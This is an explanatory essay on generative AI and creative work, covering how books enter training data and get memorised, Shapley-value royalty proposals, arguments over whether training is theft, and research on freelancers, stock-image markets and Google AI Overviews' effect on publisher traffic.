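When Spotify pays for a song, Spotify and the rights holder both know which song it is, but usually nobody can say which works contributed to a particular answer from an AI model. The reason is easiest to see by following one work, such as a hypothetical novel of 100,000 words, through the training of a language model like those behind ChatGPT.

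### One novel's way into a model

The novelist has put her first chapter on her website, where a crawler finds it. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of much of the web. Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its training data. It started from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, according to its report *Olmo 3* (2025). The complete novel is for sale and not on the open web, so it is more likely to come from a ready-made dataset. The best known of these is Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models.

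The developer strips out menus and advertisements, filters out spam and text in unwanted languages, and deletes duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies cut twelve years of Common Crawl from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens make about 37 words, so the novel comes to about 135,000 tokens. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a selection of 5.9 trillion tokens, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison. The novel would make up about one 44-millionth of that selection.

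In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of the novel, and the model predicts the next token. Suppose the text is "she hid the key under the" and the next word is "mat". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and gives "mat" 20%. Its error is

−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

which is zero when p is 100% and grows as p falls. The program calculates, for each of the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters), whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "mat" more likely, and moves it a little in that direction. It does this for the whole novel. But each adjustment combines the errors from a large batch of different texts, and later adjustments partly undo earlier ones, so at the end nobody can point to the parameters that came from this book.

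### What the model keeps

A language model is far too small to store all the text it is trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. If that also holds for models much larger than those in the study, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 has room for about 115 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. That is a fiftieth of a bit for each training token, while storing text word for word takes several bits per token even with good compression. Most of what the model retains must be patterns that many texts share, such as grammar, common facts and the conventions of a detective story.

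A model can still store some texts whole. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. A passage counted as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

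Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The big exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing made up 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to write out the entire book almost perfectly. On average, the model had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, but that average doesn't reflect how much it had memorised of either author's book.

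Duplicated text in training data "inflates memorization" (*MobileLLM-R2*, 2026), and people quote famous books all over the web. Larger models also tend to memorise more. But models of similar size from different companies differ a lot in how much of the same book they memorise, and researchers do not fully understand why. Commercial chatbots have memorised books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of a few books from one chatbot, though most of their tests recovered 10% or less.

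None of this shows that chatbots are replacing the books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) separates three things that lawsuits tend to conflate: text stored in a model, text that users can extract from it, and output that people use instead of buying the original. Cooper criticises a study that reported extracting up to 85–90% of a book from specially retrained chatbots. The study counted matches of only five words, while researchers normally require about 37. Would-be plaintiffs had been asking Cooper about using the study in court.

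Napster gave its users whole songs, and Google News gave them links. A model trained on the hypothetical novel normally gives users new text, which may compete with the novel without containing any of it, although the developer makes full copies of the novel during training. Because training creates no link back to the novel, it doesn't send the author any readers on its own.

A chatbot can also use a work it was never trained on. If someone asks about a school budget, it may search the web, load the local paper's article and add the text to the question before writing its answer. This does not change the model's parameters. The company can record which article the chatbot used, so the answer can link to it and the company could pay for each use. A publisher that blocks these fetches can keep its article out of later answers, whereas blocking a training crawler does not affect models that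 have already trained on the page.

### What one work is worth

Generative models could not exist without books, articles and pictures, but nobody would notice if a developer removed one novel from 5.9 trillion tokens of training data. Authors are therefore right to say that their work is essential, even though AI companies are also right that any given work is worth almost nothing.

The simplest way to value a work is its marginal contribution:

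v(all works) − v(all works except i)

where v is the value of a model trained on those works. The main alternative is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It is the average gain from adding work i, over all the orders in which the works could be added:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(works before i, plus i) − v(works before i)]

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing royalties using the Shapley value. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, a work that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate uses can be summed.

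Suppose a company can train a model on three archives, A, B and C. A and B are news archives covering the same events, so having both is no better than having one. C is a unique collection of court records. The model would be worth $60 million with only news, $30 million with only C, and $120 million with C and at least one news archive. The table shows what each archive adds, in millions of dollars.

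| Order of adding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **35** | **35** | **50** |
| **Marginal value** | **0** | **0** | **60** |

The marginal value is roughly the most a company would pay each owner in separate negotiations. Once the company has one news archive, it has no use for the other, so A and B would undercut each other until the price was close to zero. German newspapers were in this position with Google, which could do without any one of them. If A and B bargained together, they could threaten to withhold $90 million of value. But marginal values cannot be a general rule for fair payment. With A and B acting as one, the two sides' marginal values would be $90 million and $60 million, which add up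 to more than the whole model is worth.

Under the Shapley value, A and B get $35 million each, because either would have been valuable if the other had not existed. The archives together get the entire $120 million, which leaves nothing for the company that built the model. Wang and colleagues suggest counting the developer as another contributor, without which the archives produce nothing. In this example, the developer then gets $67.5 million, C gets $27.5 million, and A and B get $12.5 million each. The "fair" price of archive A is therefore zero, $12.5 million or $35 million, depending on the formula.

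An exact calculation needs a separately trained model for every combination of archives: seven models for three archives, and over a million for twenty. Wang and colleagues tried it with four painters, and the painter whose style the image imitated had the highest share. They expect it to work best with a handful of owners. Some approximations need less computation, but de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel judged in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (2024) that tracing individual works' contributions was still far from industrial use.

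An owner can also increase its share under the Shapley value by cheating. If the developer is left out of the calculation and A's owner enters a copy of its archive under another name, its total share would rise from $35 million to $45 million, and B's would fall to $22.5 million.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues discuss a cruder method, in which AI companies pay a percentage of their revenue and each work receives a share based on what it already earns from sales. The reasons for using sales are that popular works probably contribute more to a model and that sales figures exist. But anyone who publishes for free would get nothing.

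None of these methods accounts for the cost of producing next year's news. A payment of $12.5 million might satisfy all of Shapley's conditions and still be too little to keep A's reporters employed.

### Is training theft?

The most careful argument that training on creative work is theft is *AI Art is Theft* (2024), by the philosopher Trystan Goetze. The paper is about image generators, which are trained on captioned pictures; one common dataset has nearly 5 billion. Goetze first rejects some weaker versions of the charge, arguing that training is not a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. It is also generally not plagiarism, in Goetze's view, because generators rarely reproduce a particular image, and human beginners also imitate styles.

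The remaining argument is that training is theft of labour. John Locke argued that because people own themselves, they own their labour, and so own what they make by mixing it with materials they are free to use. For an artist, those materials are shared ideas, stories and techniques. On this view, a developer who trains a model on her pictures is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain and has no right to the cake, despite the work of baking it.

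Training a model on an artist's work differs from stealing a farmer's grain because the artist still has the work. Goetze accepts this, but argues that the wrong lies in using something without its owner's consent. The argument therefore depends on when people need consent, and human artists study one another's work all the time without asking.

Goetze replies that artists put pictures online expecting other people to learn from them, but that this understanding didn't cover mass collection by AI companies, so the companies should have asked permission. This describes what most artists expected well, but either side can cite the fact that search engines had been copying the web for two decades and publishers had tolerated it in return for visitors.

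Goetze's other reply is that generators are unfair because they work at a speed and scale no human imitator can match, and they move income from artists to large technology companies. Goetze thinks royalties would not fix this. If so, the objection is to competition rather than theft, since a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could put the same illustrators out of work. An assessment of that competition should count the benefit to people who get cheap pictures as well as the gains to the companies.

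The comparison with human learners shows that learning from someone's work isn't wrong in itself. A student who studies 500 landscapes owes the painters nothing. But no student can memorise a novel and hand out a million copies of her memory, which is roughly what happened when people downloaded Llama. Learning from a book also doesn't excuse getting it illegally. "Theft" is a reasonable word for training on pirated books, but for pages that anyone could read, the better complaint is that the companies never asked permission and gave nothing back.

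*Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders* (Bahl and Rose, 2026) focuses less on the copying than on who earns from it. It points out that Disney still pays artists when it reworks a folk tale. It suggests that companies offering AI design, music or voiceovers should pay a levy to firms that hire people. A government could impose this levy without settling whether training is theft.

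### What creative workers say they want

Campaigners often sum up their demands as consent, credit and compensation. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people about all three. Seven were artists or designers, six writers, and seven worked in software. Twelve were employees and eight freelancers.

All 20 wanted payment if a model trained on their work, though many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted to be asked first. They disagreed about credit. Some valued the recognition, while others thought nobody would know their name, or that the credit belonged to their employer. A few objected to being credited because they could not control what people would make with the model, including one product designer who was worried about far-right images.

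Consent was complicated for the people interviewed. A software engineer said of his employer that "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Several people gave permission assuming that AI was not yet good enough to replace them. One would be much more reluctant if a tool could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. Models have improved a great deal since these interviews, so the same people might not agree now. The researchers recruited a small, young sample through personal contacts and the freelance site Fiverr, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

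### Property, wages or open access

In *Labor not property*, an essay for the publisher Verso, Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argue that artists are mistaken to rely on copyright at all. Music generators mostly learn what rock or minimal techno sounds like, and no one has owned a genre. Charging for that, they argue, would turn a shared culture into property, most of which the big labels would control. They also question how the fees would be divided. Payment by number of recordings would give Joy Division less than its many imitators, and payment by streams would give Taylor Swift more than the whole history of jazz. They want artists to organise as workers instead, and AI companies to help fund a basic wage for them.

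They are right to doubt that licence fees would reach artists, since few of the freelance journalists in the British survey had ever received anything from publishers' deals with platforms. The claim about owning genres is less convincing. A licence to copy a label's recordings gives the label no power over rock music, and a developer could still hire a band to record something new. Organising as workers is difficult for people without an employer, and Kyi and colleagues note that competition law generally prevents freelancers from bargaining collectively. Somebody would also have to decide which of the millions of people with a song on Spotify count as artists.

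The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that people should be paid individually for what they contribute. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* he gave the example of automatic translation, which depends on huge numbers of sentences already translated by people who are paid nothing for that use. He proposed keeping a record of where data comes from and sending its authors small payments whenever it proves useful. He has since applied the idea, which he calls "data dignity", to generative AI.

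Lanier's proposal depends on tracing individual contributions, which training makes very difficult. Dividing the money by volume of text would be easy, but the payments would be almost too small to matter. If a company divided $1 billion equally among Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens, the hypothetical novel would earn about $23 and a 1,000-word article about 23 cents. Lanier's idea is more promising for people whose contribution is rare and identifiable, like the owner of archive C, or for new work that a company commissions for training.

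People who give their work away may not be mainly concerned with payment. In *Wait, not like that*, Molly White, a writer and Wikipedia editor, argues against retreating behind paywalls and stricter licences. She says these mostly shut out the readers the work was for, while AI companies train on fully copyrighted material anyway. She does not think it matters whether a child learns how compound interest works from Wikipedia or from ChatGPT, but she worries that AI companies will exhaust the projects they depend on. Their crawlers increase Wikipedia's costs, and answers that do not name Wikipedia bring it no new editors or donors. She wants companies to give credit and to pay for heavy use, as some already can through Wikimedia Enterprise.

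This argument is strong when applied to an encyclopedia that volunteers write in order to be read. It is much weaker for an illustrator who lives on commissions, because being credited does not pay her rent and she has no servers whose use she could charge for. White would enforce fair terms through collective agreements based on labour and contract law, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it. An AI company that can already copy the pages for free has little reason to sign unless it needs a faster connection, fresh material or protection from a lawsuit.

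## Commissions, stock images and creative jobs since 2022

Illustrators and copywriters who live on commissions lose income whenever a client uses an image generator or a chatbot instead of hiring them. These losses are hard to count because nobody records the orders that clients never place. The best evidence comes from online marketplaces such as Upwork, where clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. These clients aren't bound by long contracts, so a change in demand appears within months.

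### Freelance writing and design

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Designers, image editors and artists had similar relative declines, of 2.1% in monthly jobs and 5.2% in monthly earnings, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

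The 2% probably understates how much work the writers lost. In the same data, they became about 10% less likely to start any job in a given month, and those who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together those figures imply that the writers started about 14% fewer jobs. The gap seems to come from the economists' scale, which resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. A change of 0.02 on that scale is not a 2% change when most freelancers have no new job in most months. The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, and some of those people may have left because they had run out of work. Still, the sums were small for most of those who stayed, since the average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the platform.

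In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted job posts instead, a more direct measure of what clients want. Their data covered nearly 1.4 million posts on a large, unnamed platform from July 2021 to July 2023. The comparison group was data entry, audio and video work. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing fell by 30% relative to that group, and posts for software and web development by 21%. After the image generators arrived, posts for graphic design fell by 18% and for 3D modelling by 16%.

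The result for writing is much more convincing than the one for images. In the draft's summary figures, graphic design rose from 22.2% of all posts to 24.3% after image generators appeared, while the comparison group rose in nearly the same proportion, from 12.2% to 13.5%. Total design posts therefore fell by only about 1% relative to the comparison group. The 18% estimate is an average over countries and weeks, in which small countries seem to count as much as large ones. The same check for writing gives a fall of about 29%, close to the estimate for writing.

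Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used finer categories, sorting more than 3 million job posts into 116 groups of skills. They then used a language model, with human checks, to label 12 groups as work ChatGPT could replace, 59 as work it could assist and 45 as unaffected. Demand for the replaceable skills fell by 25% relative to the unaffected ones, but by only 7% in absolute terms. The rest of the gap came from growth in other work, which writers and translators did not share in.

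| | Data | Comparison group | Writing | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | About 80,000 freelancers, January 2022 to April 2023 | Less-affected occupations | Earnings −5.2% | Earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.4 million posts, July 2021 to July 2023 | Data entry, audio and video | Posts −30% | Posts −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Over 3 million posts, January 2021 to September 2023 | 45 unaffected groups of skills | Posts −25%, all replaceable skills | – |

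The declines varied widely by kind of writing. Job posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59% and for real estate copy by 52%, while those for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Teutloff and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Meanwhile, demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

Some freelancers can earn as much or more even when fewer jobs are posted. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and offered higher pay, though more freelancers competed for them. This may be why *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that web developers on a freelance platform got more work and earned more after ChatGPT's release, even though Demirci and colleagues found fewer posts for such work. *AI and Jobs* also found that translators lost both work and earnings.

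All these studies stop in 2023, when many clients had barely tried ChatGPT or image generators. They measure the effect of early versions that newer models have long since surpassed. The effect could well be larger now. It might also be smaller outside these platforms. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, notes that they cover only a small part of the labour market.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful follow-up, though it comes from employees of OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that freelancers still have a future. It compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Between early 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall, and the decline has continued. The table shows how the shares of some creative categories changed over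 the following year.

| Share of Upwork posts | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

These figures are shares of a changing total, with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of each change AI caused. They fit the earlier pattern, in which writing lost much more than design. Content writing makes up 14% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample. Most of those conversations probably did not replace a commission, since few people would hire a copywriter for something like a birthday speech, but freelance writers would notice if even a small fraction did.

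Chin and colleagues caution against explaining everything by substitution. In 43 of 63 categories, the share of posts fell where ChatGPT use was heavy or rose where it was light, but the other 20 did not fit this pattern.

### When a stock-image marketplace admitted AI

Newspapers, bloggers and businesses often license ready-made "stock" images instead of commissioning new ones. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock image marketplaces. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images if artists labelled them. It kept AI images out of some markets, mainly for legal reasons connected with brand names, and the economists used those markets as a comparison group. Prices could not respond, because buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each licence.

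The economists have since revised their estimates. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented the newer ones.

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists, all | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −23% | −29% |
| Sales, all images | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | a substantial fall | −28% |

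The revisions are large, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their direction is the same in both versions. In the newer figures, markets that would have sold 100 images without AI sold 182, 72 by artists working without AI and 110 by artists using it. About a quarter of the AI sales (28 of the 110) therefore replaced sales of other artists' work. The other 82 were additional, and buyers presumably gained from them, since they paid no more and found more images worth using.

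This is some of the best evidence that AI output competes with the kind of work used to train models. Sales of images made without AI dropped by 28% and the number of artists making them by 29%, so the average artist who remained sold about as many images as before. The losses fell mostly on artists who stopped making such images, although some of them may have switched to AI instead of giving up. The average quality of images made without AI, measured by the sales that the economists' model predicted, rose by 2%, which suggests that weaker artists were more likely to stop.

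Goldberg and Lam found much less crowding-out in markets for pictures of people. A recognisable model has to sign a release, which may be harder to arrange for an AI-generated face. Crowding-out was greater in small, specialised markets, and production in some of them turned almost entirely to AI. The 2025 version found that AI increased the variety of images on offer. The 2026 version gives a less positive assessment because many AI images closely resemble one another, which may limit their value to buyers.

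AI images have since become a large part of other catalogues. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that Adobe's marketplace had taken in over 300 million of them in three years, while photographers had needed 20 years to upload as many real photographs. These figures don't measure sales, however, and many of the AI images may never sell.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined Pixiv, a large site where artists post anime- and manga-style work to attract followers and clients. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not mainly use AI posted less, and their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style across pictures. Bookmarks help illustrators find paying followers, so fewer bookmarks could reduce their income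 even if nobody copied their drawings.

Artists probably had reasons besides competition to post less. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced its own image generator and allowed members' work to be used as training data by default. Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works, compared with artists who make crafts. Some may have been protecting their pictures from training rather than responding to lost sales. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, reports that creators on the Chinese platform Lofter also became less active after it launched a generator. Creators on another platform, Graffiti Kingdom, became more active, at least for a time, after it banned AI art. The ban both reduced competition and showed artists that the site supported them, so the comparison can't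 separate the two motives.

### Fewer jobs, steady pay?

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and sound recording account for nearly half of the loss, and written publishing for more than 70,000 jobs. The film and television industry has lost almost a third of its workforce. Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, says that only the 2001 and 2008 recessions brought losses of similar length and severity, and that there is no general recession this time.

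Politano is cautious about attributing the job losses to AI. Hollywood studios have been merging and moving production abroad, and audiences have been leaving traditional media for people who post their own videos. Newspapers and magazines were shedding jobs decades before ChatGPT. Media companies also say little about their use of AI, partly because it could weaken their copyrights. Politano suggests that the clearest sign of AI's influence may be that every kind of digital creative industry is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing.

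AI could explain that pattern, but a move from television to social media could explain it equally well. The timing also doesn't fit AI well. The four years began before ChatGPT's release, and film has lost the most jobs, although AI could write passable advertising copy well before it could produce a usable film scene. Video and animation is one of the creative categories that gained share on Upwork. Demand for video may be shifting from studios to freelancers who edit for social media, which would hurt Hollywood workers but would not be mainly an effect of AI. AI more plausibly contributed to the losses in graphic design and publishing, though in publishing it would have added to a long-running decline.

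Christos Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University and the polling company Gallup, found no comparable decline in pay. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations whose tasks language models could largely perform or assist with to those where the models could do little. Composers and music directors score about 0.70 on the exposure index he used, special effects artists 0.54 and dancers 0.04, as he reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* for Gallup. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings grew about as fast in the more exposed occupations as in the others. The estimated differences were slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Employment growth was weaker in some of the exposed occupations in 2023.

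The two findings are compatible. Politano counts everyone in an industry, including a studio's carpenters and accountants, while Makridis follows artists, including those at a bank or a toy company. Politano's figures run to summer 2026, and Makridis's earnings data stop in 2024. A comparison between more and less exposed artists also misses any loss that both groups share.

Pay can also look steady because people who lose their jobs drop out of the figures, as with musicians' average incomes after Napster. Makridis expects jobs and contracts to change before wages do. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, he warns against treating his results as reassurance that artists face no risk of displacement. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the team behind the Upwork study, argues that conventional statistics may miss early effects that freelancers already feel, because ordinary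 employment contracts bundle many tasks and change slowly.

In Makridis's data, artists in exposed occupations have worked longer hours since 2022. Their earnings rose modestly in 2023, but part of that gain faded in 2024. Longer hours for roughly the same money would mean lower hourly pay. He suggests that artists may be spending the time on extra drafts and experiments, which could benefit them later.

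The exposure index may also place some of the artists most at risk in the wrong group, because it measures what language models can do, while illustrators and photographers compete mainly with image generators. The study is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about illustrators in particular, or about 2026.

### What creators say they have lost

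In a 2026 survey of British illustrators, 46% said they had lost work to AI. Surveys like this cover private commissions that never appear on Upwork. But like the surveys of authors' incomes, they depend on who chooses to reply, and illustrators who have just lost a client to an image generator have more reason to reply than those with plenty of work.

Who chooses to answer a survey can greatly affect its results. Suppose 2,000 illustrators receive a questionnaire, 500 answer it and 230 of those, or 46%, say they have lost work. The true share among all 2,000 could be anywhere from 11.5%, if none of the others has lost work, to 86.5%, if all of them have. More replies from the same kind of people would do little to fix this. A July 2026 survey of UK copywriters had 573 respondents. A random sample of that size would normally give percentages accurate to within about four points, but these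 respondents were self-selected, and that margin of error does not cover the resulting bias.

Respondents can also be wrong about the cause. Clients rarely explain why they stop commissioning work, so an illustrator may blame AI when the client's budget was cut, or blame the budget when the client has started using AI. Questions about lost work miss new commissions from other clients. A self-selected survey can still establish that some illustrators are losing work to AI and describe the kinds of job they are losing. As with the income surveys, a change over time would be more reliable than the level in any one year, provided that similar people replied each year. None of these surveys can measure the share of a profession's income lost to AI.

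### Creators who use the tools

Many people who fear AI also work with it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 13 were in both groups. A graphic designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. A marketer was pleased that AI let him get much more done.

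About one in four American artists told Gallup that they used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. The artists used it especially to generate ideas. In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis describes the link between adopting AI and artists' earnings as "somewhat positive", though the estimates are imprecise.

The figures for freelancers look better. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, writes that freelancers with AI-related skills earn around 40% more than comparable freelancers without them. On Upwork, fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. These figures don't show that an illustrator who learns to use an image generator will earn 40% more, because AI-related projects often combine more kinds of work, clients may not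 pay the budget they post, and the people who learned these skills early may already have been the most adaptable.

Whether faster work raises a creator's income depends mostly on what happens to the price. In an invented example, a designer charges $300 for a logo that takes her three days, and earns $2,100 a month from seven of them. With AI, each logo takes half a day. If she can keep her price, she earns six times as much for each day's work. But her competitors have the same tools, and if they push the price down to $60, she needs 35 orders a month to earn what she did before. Some of those orders will come from small businesses that could never have paid $300. If three times as many clients across the market buy logos at the lower price, designers' combined income still falls by 40%.

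Those clients gain in the same way as the family that could afford a photograph but not a painting. Most of the additional sales in the stock-image market seem to be gains of this kind. But Goldberg and Lam do not weigh buyers' gains against artists' losses, and they worry that if too many artists leave, there will be less original work, including for training future models.

Beginners may have the most to lose. The sociologists Petre and Ticona argue that AI will most quickly replace the routine jobs that help young artists improve and pay their bills. The artist Karla Ortiz, for example, supported herself early in her career by colouring comics and making art for video game companies.

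The freelance studies only partly support this. Teutloff and colleagues found fewer openings for novices in work that AI can assist, but in work that it can replace, demand for beginners and experts fell by similar amounts. Hui and colleagues found that a good record did not protect freelancers, and that the most successful may have lost more than the rest. They suggest that top freelancers kept their prices high when a cheap substitute appeared, or that weaker ones gained more from using AI themselves. Newcomers who can't get a first commission may never get the years of paid practice that established illustrators have already had. Surveys of working illustrators will not include these newcomers.

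## AI answers in search and the loss of visits to publishers, 2024 to 2026

Since May 2024, Google has answered many American searches with an AI Overview, a few machine-written sentences that usually appear above the links. News sites lose income when readers stop visiting, and publishers say that Overviews keep readers away from the pages that supplied the information. This complaint is easier to check than illustrators' complaint about lost commissions, because websites count their visits and researchers can hide Overviews from some people and not from others.

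### How an Overview replaces a visit

When someone asks Google how much a town's school budget will change next year, the results may include an AI Overview, a summary of relevant pages from the search index with links to some of them. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the summary, much as a chatbot answers a question after searching the web. Unlike a chatbot's answer, an Overview appears without anyone asking for it, if Google's software classifies the question as suitable. Google also offers AI Mode, where users can ask Gemini follow-up questions in a conversation.

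The short extracts on Google News seem to have brought publishers more readers than they kept away. But an AI Overview can combine facts from different sites, such as the size of a budget cut and the date of the vote, which may leave the reader with nothing to look up. Overviews could still help publishers if people clicked the links in them, or if easier searching led people to search more.

### An experiment that hid the Overviews

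Agarwal and Sen measured the net effect in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,065 Americans who browsed with Chrome and searched mainly with Google. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It changed nothing for 396 people, and for 374 it removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. In the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or were unsure, so few could have behaved differently because they had guessed the study's purpose.

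In April, Agarwal and Sen published an estimate that an Overview cut clicks on organic (unpaid) results by 38%. They revised it to 39.8% in June, according to PPC Land.

| Searches that trigger an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April version | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Organic clicks per search, June version | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches that led to no other site, June version | 73% | 54% |
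| Clicks on advertisements per search, April version | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews appeared on 42% of searches in the April version and 41% in the June version. On searches with no Overview for the extension to hide, both groups clicked at similar rates, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Removing one from the top raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing one from further down made no difference. The highest-ranked result gained the most, from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks, so Overviews took the most clicks from the sites that Google ranks as the best answers. The effect was clear for searches seeking information, which made up 71% of the total. It was not clear for searches for a particular website or for something to buy, but there were fewer of those.

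The experiment found no change in clicks on advertisements, so Google seems to have earned nothing extra from advertising. People clicked so few advertisements, however, that a small change could have gone unnoticed. In the invented example of the school-budget article, by contrast, the search site earned two cents from every reader who stayed. It is therefore unclear whether Google gained what publishers lost.

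Google may still benefit if Overviews stop people from leaving for ChatGPT. *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* (Silverio, 2026) reports that half of American adults now use chatbots and that growth in Google's search revenue has slowed for two quarters in a row. This fits Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's argument that competing AI firms have less reason than a single dominant firm to limit what they take from publishers.

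People searched about as often with Overviews as without them, and both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert visits without measurably improving search. That may be too harsh, because hiding Overviews led the average person to make only about eight more visits to other sites in two weeks. Few people would change their rating of Google over such a small difference, even if Overviews had saved them a few minutes. Across all of Google's users, though, those visits add up to a very large number.

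The experiment covered only desktop computers, and many people search mostly on their phones. People who are paid to let a program track their browsing may also search differently from everyone else. The experiment lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether people come to rely on Overviews more over time. Agarwal and Sen counted visits to websites of every kind, so publishers may have lost more or less than the average website.

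The AI Mode results are exploratory. The AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as usual. But many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were no longer a random group. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction at only 2.9 out of 5. People who choose to use AI Mode may like it more and click differently.

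### What one site would lose

Suppose a site would get 1,000,000 visits a month from Google if Overviews did not exist, and 42% of those visits would come from searches that now trigger one. If the affected visits fall by 38%, the site loses

1,000,000 × 0.42 × 0.38 = 159,600 visits

or about 16%. At two cents of advertising per visit, that is roughly $3,200 a month. The 39.8% estimate raises the loss to 167,160 visits, nearly 17%.

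This estimate assumes that the site's visitors behave like the people in the experiment, on phones as well as computers, and that they search as often as before. It also assumes that 42% of searches account for 42% of visits, which is reasonable because, with Overviews hidden, the affected searches led to almost as many clicks per search as the others. The experiment's totals for all searches imply a loss of 13% to 19%, depending on the counting method.

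| Share of visits from affected searches | Visits lost at 38% | Visits lost at 39.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76,000 | 79,600 |
| 42% | 159,600 | 167,160 |
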